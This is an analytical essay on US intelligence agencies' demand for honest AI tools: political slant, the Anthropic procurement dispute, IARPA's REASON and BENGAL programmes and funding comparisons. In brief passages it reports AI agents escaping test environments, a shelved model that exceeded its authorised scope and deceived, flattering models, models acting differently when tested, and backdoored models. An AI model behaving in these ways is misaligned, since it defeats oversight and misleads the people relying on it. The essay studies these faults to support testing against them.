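*President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025) presents the order as protection against answers that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. The order responds to real failures. It describes a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures because its developer had trained it to put diversity ahead of accuracy. An analyst could not trust a tool that did this to historical facts. Developers make value judgements whether or not the government has rules, and a buyer that doesn't ask about those judgements accepts them. The order also does not regulate the private market, and it lets vendors comply with the neutrality principle by disclosing their instructions or test results.

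Critics argue that the government is not a neutral buyer. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reported that Trump said at the signing that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) compares the order to China's state-driven approach and describes it as encouraging companies to censor their chatbots. A vendor may lose a contract over an answer that annoys officials, but officials are much less likely to complain about an answer that wrongly favours them, so it is safer for the vendor to favour them. Training a model on ratings from users who already hold a mistaken belief has the same weakness.

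The order's definition of DEI shows where the two cases differ. It includes suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, which any analyst should oppose. But it also includes "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Whether systemic racism exists in a particular institution is a question of fact. An analyst might need to know whether a foreign army's promotion rules hold back officers from an ethnic minority, because officers with no prospects may join a coup. A vendor that trained its model to avoid the concept would make it worse at answering such questions.

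The truth-seeking principle seems likely to help if agencies test for it. A neutrality rule that named no ideology would probably help too, because naming one doctrine encourages vendors to correct bias in only one direction. The budget office left the doctrine's name out of its guidance, which makes the guidance somewhat better than the order, though the order has not changed.

### The dispute over Anthropic

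A dispute in 2026 raised the question of who may set a model's behaviour. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's model, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic objected to two of these, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in August that these actions were unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements, and called the government's record justifying them "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

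A federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 the other way on 25 September, under a different law with a broader definition of risk. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority thought the way Anthropic had trained Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company could not access the model after delivery. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

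The government's position is partly persuasive because elected officials, unlike a software company, answer to voters for military decisions. Seventeen former national security officials replied in a court filing that no developer can keep a promise to build safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could get that developer excluded.

The case concerned limits on use, but its reasoning could also matter for honesty. If a developer trained its model not to overstate evidence, an official who wanted a firmer report could call that a constraint too. No court seems to have considered such a case. NSPM-11 also requires models to be "steerable", which it defines as allowing someone to shape their internal behaviour to pursue given objectives. An agency could use that ability to add or remove a slant.

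### How to detect an institutional slant

Publishing the instructions is the easiest safeguard. Anyone who read the invented line about gangs in the system prompt would see the problem. An agency cannot publish a classified tool's instructions, but it could show them to its analysts, its inspector general and the congressional committees. These reviewers would need to see the agency's own additions as well as the vendor's, with a record of who asked for each change and why. NSPM-11 requires government approval before a vendor can materially modify a model that agencies depend on, but it does not require agencies to disclose their own changes. Reading the instructions also would not reveal a slant that came from training or from the choice of documents.

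**Paired questions with the politics reversed** can find some of what the instructions miss. The evaluator gives the tool the same reports twice and changes only which conclusion would help the government. These results are invented:

| Evidence that a government directs a gang | Policy depends on a link | Policy depends on there being no link |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 45% | 20% |
| Strong | 85% | 65% |

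The tool responds to evidence, since its estimates rise by 40 points or more when the evidence is strong. But they also rise by 20 to 25 points when the government wants a link, which wouldn't happen if the tool were independent.

This test catches a tool that defers to whatever policy it reads about, but not one that has learned a fixed view of a particular country, because that view stays the same whichever policy the evaluator describes. To detect a fixed view, the evaluator can change the country's name instead, though some difference in the answers may be justified because real governments have different records. Equal treatment is also not enough by itself, since a tool that answered "50%" to every question would pass every paired test.

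The evaluator therefore also needs past questions with known answers, half of which turned out the way the government of the day had hoped. If a tool gets 40 of them wrong and its errors have no political direction, about 20 should favour the official line. If 31 do, chance is a poor explanation, because a fair coin gives 31 or more heads in 40 tosses only about once in 3,000 tries. The two halves should be about equally hard, and all the questions should come from after the end of the model's training data.

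Outside testing matters because whoever picks the questions can hide a slant. Vendors have contracts to protect. Section 6603 makes the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer responsible for testing standards, but that officer works under the director. NSPM-11 sends the agencies' testing methods to White House officials for review before publication. Congress could have its own auditors run the paired questions, with cleared analysts from each party's staff choosing half.

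Protecting analysts who dissent could catch slants in AI tools that nobody thought to test for. An analyst who has followed Venezuela for ten years may notice that a tool's summaries have started leaving out the government's raids on the gang. Vought's guidance requires agencies to let users report biased answers, but this requirement does not cover national security systems. Analysts could presumably complain to the ombuds about a slanted tool, but they also need a route that does not end with the director, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee. Their complaints will be stronger if they can attach the prompt, the answer and the reports that the tool left out.

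## Whether the demand pays for honesty research and gives it standing

Testing an AI tool for flattery, slant or invented sources costs money, and somebody has to develop the tests first. Intelligence agencies that want honest tools could pay for this research. Their demand could also give it standing, if legislators, buyers and other researchers took it more seriously because intelligence work requires honest tools. Either could happen without the other, since an agency could fund a project on confabulation that nobody else notices, or a senator could praise ICD 203 without voting to fund research.

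The agencies need the research. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated across the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran, and falsely claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. A Special Operations analyst had given a chatbot some classified signals intelligence and public information, including details from the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write the report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and found the mistake. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* retells Lillis and Cohen's CNN story.

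The account relies on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. If it is right, a machine's judgement about the cargo reached commanders as if it were information, which rule e(3) is meant to prevent. One source also told CNN that similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the agencies. But a need for research does not mean that anyone is funding it. The best place to look for the money is IARPA, ODNI's research funder, which has two relevant programmes.

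### REASON

REASON (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online) would let an analyst press a button and receive comments on her draft, much as a grammar checker comments on spelling. According to SAM Daily's *Broad Agency Announcement (BAA) for Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online (REASON)* (2023), a reprint of the official call for proposals, every team has to build software that finds more evidence for and against the draft's claims, identifies strengths and weaknesses in its reasoning, and turns the results into useful comments.

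The programme's manager, Steven Rieber, is a philosopher who once worked in ODNI's integrity and standards unit. He told DefenseScoop (*IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips*) that analysts rarely had time for the structured methods he used to teach. In his example, the software finds a report that contradicts the draft, so the analyst lowers her confidence.

Cooper (2023) reports that each phase has several test cycles of about 20 problems, each consisting of a question and a draft report. An independent team runs the evaluation. If a tool found the important contrary evidence in 16 of 20 drafts, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 92%, so IARPA would need to combine several cycles to tell a good tool from a mediocre one.

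DefenseScoop says the programme has two phases, of 24 and 18 months, whereas Cooper says it has three. Proposals were due in May 2023, so much of the work should be finished by now. But IARPA's *REASON*, the programme's web page, lists dozens of organisations that presented themselves to potential partners without naming the winners or giving the budget. Few published papers, if any, seem to credit REASON.

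REASON is mainly meant to improve the analyst's argument, with the AI tool's honesty as a means to that end. It still needs a tool that will contradict its user, because comments that only praised the draft would be useless. A developer who succeeded at the first task would have built a tool that avoids flattering its user in at least one respect, though IARPA does not describe the aim that way.

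### BENGAL

BENGAL, short for Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, is closer to what AI researchers mean by honesty research. IARPA's *BENGAL* describes a two-year effort beginning in 2026 on three topics: confabulation, protecting sensitive information, and unreliable or deliberately corrupted sources. Carnegie Mellon, Columbia, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California lead the work, and Los Alamos National Laboratory does the independent testing. Rieber now manages this programme too.

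IARPA asked for methods that catch confabulations while keeping, and even encouraging, sound inferences. Its first technical description, *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (2023), pointed out that developers can reduce confabulation by restricting a model to statements that a trusted document supports, but that this also blocks good inferences. A tool restricted in this way could report that half a brigade has leave for the next two weeks, but not that the brigade is therefore unlikely to move, which is the part the customer needs.

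The same document gives each team 12 months to show that its idea works, with software and results due in months 4, 7 and 10. IARPA can then pay for another 12 months. Teams design their own tests, choose numerical targets and explain why the targets are difficult. The independent testers check the results and confirm that the software runs. The finished software must work on different language models and on different versions of each.

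Letting teams design their own tests suits early research, because nobody yet knows the best way to measure these faults. But if a team fills its test set with obvious inventions, Los Alamos could confirm that a detector caught 90% of them and the detector could still miss many of the subtler ones in an analyst's work. Adding a shared test set that the teams had not seen would help.

Columbia's project is called CEDAR, and *CEDAR project aims to reduce LLM hallucinations* (Adams, 2026) describes the part based at the University of Illinois. The project aims to train models to detect when they lack the knowledge to respond, and to answer "I don't know". It also checks whether a model's answers stay the same at several "temperatures", a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Dilek Hakkani-Tur, one of the project's leaders, acknowledges that no current method can detect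 a model that is confidently wrong at all temperatures.

### What IARPA removed from BENGAL

BENGAL has changed since IARPA announced it. The table compares its current description with IARPA's *BENGAL* (2023), a leaflet from December of that year.

| | December 2023 | Current description |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2024 | 2026 |
| Bias in models, and using models to produce diverse perspectives | A research topic | No longer a topic |
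| Confabulation | A research topic | Kept, with the same wording |
| Sensitive information | A research topic | Kept |
| Unreliable or corrupted sources | A research topic | Kept |
| What agency applications must avoid | "Unwarranted biases and toxic outputs", and errors | Errors, leaks of sensitive information, and failure when inputs are corrupted |

The programme's name still begins with "Bias Effects", although bias is no longer among its topics.

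The obvious explanation is political, since the Trump administration has attacked much earlier government work on AI bias. But IARPA may instead have received no good proposals on the topic or run short of money for it. IARPA gives no reason in its published descriptions. In 2024 its director still put bias first when he described the programme to an industry conference, according to Hansen (2024).

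The lost topic was the one most relevant to standards a and b. IARPA's technical description had covered cognitive, ideological, demographic and cultural biases that might promote or suppress content "with the effect of misleading a user". A tool that leaves out rebel defeats because its customer hopes for a rebel victory has this kind of bias. The topic also included finding analysts' blind spots and producing the views they had missed, which might have helped when many analysts use one model and tend to settle on the same interpretation. What remains fits the sourcing rules well but has little to do with the independence rule.

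Hansen reported in 2024 that IARPA had chosen its teams and that the programme had begun that year, but IARPA now gives the start as 2026. Slow contracting may explain the difference. Either way, IARPA wrote the topics in 2023, before most of the research on flattery and faithful reasoning that an agency would want to build on.

### Whether any of the money goes to sycophancy or deception

No public IARPA programme seems to be explicitly about sycophancy. The closest result comes from CEDAR. Hakkani-Tur told Adams that models are more likely to agree with earlier statements in a conversation when they are attributed to humans. Her team is trying to correct this by rewriting the conversation as a list of plain facts and by attributing earlier remarks to AI agents instead of people.

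This idea is promising for an agency because it requires no access to the model's training. Software could change "my branch chief is sure the convoy is preparing an attack" to "one view is that the convoy is preparing an attack" before the model reads it. But the rewriting also hides the source of an opinion that deserves some weight. Adams gives no figures for the effect and names no paper, so its size is hard to judge. The team also treats the effect as a cause of confabulation in long conversations, not as a problem of flattering the customer.

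Deliberate deception by models gets even less attention. In its 2023 description of BENGAL, IARPA warned that models "may conceal threats to users", either by accident of training or because a designer put the threat there. It suggested that teams estimate the likelihood that a model is trying to extract secrets from its user. IARPA treated this form of deception as a matter of information security, and its *Using BENGAL to Reveal Large Language Models’ Stripes* (2023) compared the planned software to an antivirus scan. Hansen mentions another programme, TrojAI, which defends AI systems against malicious attacks, such as hidden behaviour planted in a model.

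The agencies therefore pay for protection against a model that an enemy has tampered with. There is no public sign that they pay to find out whether an ordinary commercial model would tell an analyst something that its own information indicates is false, even though many analysts already use such models. Classified programmes might fund this research, but outsiders cannot tell.

### How the sums compare

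Neither BENGAL's budget nor REASON's appears to be public, which is common for intelligence spending. ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) gives a total of $81.9 billion, and the office declined to release any other classified figures. Universities sometimes announce their awards, though, which gives a rough idea of scale. Syracuse University (2017) received $11.5 million over 50 months for one project in CREATE, an earlier IARPA programme on human reasoning. University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* describes a grant from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that the university shared with New York University.

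Other funders have been more open. OpenAI announced its Superalignment Fast Grants in December 2023, the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals on AI safety in February 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025.

| Funder | Programme or award | Amount announced | Connection with honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Technical AI safety research | $40 million | Included research on models that pretend to share their developers' aims |
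| UK AI Security Institute | Alignment Project | £15 million at launch | Part of a broader programme on controlling AI |
| OpenAI | Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million | Suggested a lie detector for AI as one possible project |
| IARPA | One CREATE team, at Syracuse | $11.5 million | Human reasoning only |
| DARPA | One award, to Maryland and New York University | $1.8 million | Tests of accuracy and robustness |
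| IARPA | BENGAL, five lead organisations | Not public | Confabulation and unreliable sources |

If each of BENGAL's five teams received as much as the Maryland team, the programme would cost $9 million. If each received Syracuse's yearly rate of about $2.8 million, it would cost about $28 million over two years. This is only a guess based on two unrelated awards, but it suggests that BENGAL may be about the size of a single large programme from one of the other funders, which is respectable for academic research. It would also be less than one dollar in 5,000 of what the intelligence agencies spend over the same two years.

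The table leaves out AI companies' spending on their own research staff, which is probably the largest source of money. The companies do not publish figures for honesty research alone, and the work is hard to separate from ordinary product development because a model that invents fewer facts is also easier to sell.

Defence money has supported some published work on confabulation. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), which proposes a way to train models to confabulate less without losing other abilities, acknowledges support from a DARPA programme and the National Science Foundation. Research on influences that models leave out of their explanations bears more directly on flattery, and it can have quite different funders. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) acknowledges support from a training programme for AI safety researchers, an OpenAI grant and a British research council. Two papers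 are weak evidence about a whole field, though the split matches BENGAL's choice of topics.

The agencies' money is also not very secure. BENGAL is a "seedling", IARPA's term for a short project that may lead to a larger one, and its second year depends on the results of the first. AP (2025) reported that ODNI, IARPA's parent, would cut its budget by more than $700 million a year. It is unclear how much of the cut, if any, fell on research. In April, IARPA (2026) released five new AI programmes meant to deliver "mission-critical innovation", and ExecutiveGov (2026) describes a new emphasis on moving technology into use quickly and using commercial products. Honesty research could suit that approach if it produces working software, as BENGAL requires. It will be harder to get funding for slower questions, such as what would count as a model believing something.

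### Who cites the analytic standards

The clearest evidence of standing is in the REASON notice. IARPA justified the programme by pointing out that argumentation is "central" to the analytic standards in ICD 203, and it listed sourcing, uncertainty, the separation of information from assumptions, and logical argument. A contracting office then published this as the official reason for spending public money. Rieber's background is also significant, because he came from the office that looks after the standards and turned a problem he had seen there into a research programme.

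For BENGAL, however, IARPA cites no analytic standard in either its 2023 technical description or its current one, although its demand that applications "preserve attribution to original sources" closely resembles ICD 206. It presents confabulation as one of several "threats and vulnerabilities", alongside leaks and poisoned data. BENGAL, which studies the honesty of AI more directly than the other programme, therefore gets its standing from security. This may well be an effective way to win funding, but it favours research on faults that look like attacks. Flattery pleases the user and involves no adversary, so it is harder to present as a threat.

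Some researchers cite the standards. Blasch and colleagues built their scorecard on the nine tradecraft standards, and McMahon turned two of them into criteria for AI tools. But these researchers work in or near the government. In the main papers on sycophancy and confabulation, the justification is mostly harm to ordinary users, and it does not appear to depend on ICD 203.

There is little sign of it in Congress either. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill the committee reported in May, devotes 11 sections to AI. Two are about research, one on how AI might contribute to accidental escalation and the other on how hostile AI systems interact with the agencies' own. The bill would also have agencies clearly label AI outputs used to choose targets, which has something in common with the sourcing rules. Section 703 is about improving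 the agencies' AI policies, standards and guidance, and would be the natural place to mention ICD 203. No section title refers to honesty or analytic standards.

ICD 505's design requirement gives officials who buy finished tools a reason to ask about the standards. Public examples of contracts that do so are hard to find, but most such contracts would not be public. On this evidence, the demand has given honesty research some standing inside the agencies' own research office and very little outside it.

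ODNI's 2025 budget cut also suggests that such standing has limited value. When she announced the cut, Tulsi Gabbard said that the agencies' core mission was to "find the truth and provide objective, unbiased, timely intelligence". She used this language, which is close to that of ICD 203, to justify making the office that maintains the directive much smaller. Officials of any party can praise objectivity without committing money to it, so their praise is weak evidence that they will fund a test of it.

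### Whether companies would do the work anyway

AI companies have their own reasons to make models honest, and far more money and computing power than IARPA. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters relayed the news from the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, and deception was reportedly part of the concern.

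This is fairly good evidence for the sceptics. OpenAI delayed income from a flagship product because of how the model behaved, and intelligence agencies had no reported part in the decision. It is weaker evidence about honesty in particular, because a model that exceeds its permissions has not necessarily misled anyone. The decision may also be partly a response to events earlier in the year, when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and the company came under heavy public pressure.

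It also took a severe fault to stop the release. OpenAI had released the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 because the users who tried it liked it. A company will probably catch a model that lies about its actions, since that is dangerous and embarrassing. It has less reason to care whether the model raises an estimate from 60% to 70% because an analyst seems to want a higher figure, or drops the phrase that marks an agent's report as second-hand. Few of its other customers would notice either fault.

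That leaves work for the agencies to fund. They have the documents, the specialised rules and the analysts, and they can hire testers who do not work for the vendor. If IARPA cancelled BENGAL, the companies would continue their research on confabulation much as before, but it might be a long time before anyone built a public test of whether a model preserves a source descriptor.

### Honesty to the customer and honesty to everyone

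Intelligence agencies deceive people as part of their work. They give their officers cover stories, and they want adversaries to misjudge what the agencies know. ICD 203 protects the customer and does not cover what an agency tells a foreign government. An agency could therefore want a model that never misleads an analyst but is good at misleading a border guard. Many honesty researchers want a model that does not try to deceive anyone, so they might reasonably question whether they share a goal with the agencies.

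BENGAL's topic on sensitive information shows how the two can sometimes be reconciled. Suppose an agency has an informant in a certain port, and a visiting officer without the right clearance asks a tool whether the agency has one there.

| The tool's reply | Protects the secret | Honest to the officer |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, we have one." | No | Yes |
| "I can't discuss sources." | Yes, if it always gives this reply | Yes |
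| "No, we have nobody there." | Yes | No |
| "I don't know", from a model that has had the fact removed | Yes | Yes |

Refusing works only if the tool also refuses when there is no informant, because otherwise the refusal reveals the answer. The last row is what IARPA calls "unlearning". In 2023 it asked for ways to remove a fact from a model and ruled out projects that only filter what the model writes. A model that has lost the fact can deny knowing it without lying. Its answer is less informative than it could be, but a tool can withhold information and still be honest as long as it does not create a false impression.

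Cover stories are different, because their purpose is to create a false belief. Much of the research would still be useful to people who reject that purpose. A method that detects invented sources works for any reader, and a test that catches a model lying to an analyst can also be used on a model that lies to the public. The risk lies in training, because a developer who rewarded a model for writing convincing falsehoods for one audience would need evidence that it did not use the same skill on another. "Deceive only the people we choose" also seems a more fragile rule for a model to learn than "do not deceive". An agency that cares about its analysts therefore has a selfish reason to keep deception work away from the models they use.

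### What outsiders can learn from the results

Agencies' research funding helps others only if they share some of the findings, and BENGAL is more open than one might expect. IARPA excluded any approach that needs classified data, and told teams working on sensitive information to simulate it with unclassified material. Four of the five lead organisations are universities, whose researchers generally want to publish. Because the methods must work on many language models, a hospital or a newspaper could in principle use them too.

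The evidence from use stays secret. The public knows about the Chinese ship only because four people talked to CNN. An aviation authority would publish an inquiry into a near miss that serious, and every airline could learn from it. Other agencies may not know which chatbot was involved, since CNN could not determine whether it was a commercial product or the government's own. The agencies probably have the world's best collection of errors that AI tools make in intelligence analysis, but it does little to help anyone trying to prevent more of them.

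The agencies could release some of this without exposing sources. REASON's practice problems, each with a question and a draft report, would make a good public test if IARPA wrote them from unclassified material. Researchers could add a sentence giving the analyst's opinion and see whether the tool's comments changed. Intelligence work still lacks such a test of flattery. An agency could also publish counts of AI errors by type, much as hospitals do with medical mistakes, without giving the subject of each report. Developers would train their models on any public test, so the agencies would have to withhold some of the problems.

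### Intent and what testers can see

ICD 203 reviews assess the finished product, and most IARPA-funded tests assess a model's answers. Neither shows whether a false statement was a mistake or a deception. This matters to researchers who worry that a model might behave well whenever it detects a test and differently afterwards. A programme that only counts false statements could certify such a model.

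Whether a chatbot was confused or lying often matters less to a customer. Commanders who send aircraft after the wrong ship are in the same trouble either way, and checking the cargo against the manifest would protect them in both cases. A test can also check for something like intent by changing the pressure on a model while keeping the evidence fixed, as MASK does. The agencies could fund more tests like it.

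IARPA's rules push teams away from studying a model's internal activity, where many researchers hope to find signs of deception. Methods have to work across different models, and IARPA asked teams to explain any case in which a black-box method, one that sees only a model's inputs and outputs, would not be enough. These requirements are sensible for a buyer whose vendors may not let it look inside their products.

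Those hopes may be too high, at least for now. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of confabulation. In the first, the model writes something false that has little connection to what it learned about the subject. In the second, it draws on real associations but still gets the fact wrong. For example, it may write that a general was born in the capital because so much of its training text places him there. The study tested a check that measures how consistent the model's answers are when it is asked the same question five times. A score of 1.0 means the check always ranks a false statement as more suspicious than a true one, and 0.5 is chance. For LLaMA, an open model, the check scored 0.84 on the first kind of error and 0.62 on the second. Methods that read the model's internal activity had the same weakness, because the model produces a false statement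 built on real associations through much the same process of recall as a true one.

At one setting, the consistency check caught 60% of the second kind of error but also flagged 32% of true statements. If one statement in ten were false in this way, only about one flag in six would be correct. An analyst who had to investigate every flag would soon start ignoring them. These are sincere mistakes, if a model can be sincere, and a model trying to deceive might be even harder to catch because it could learn to give the same false answer every time.
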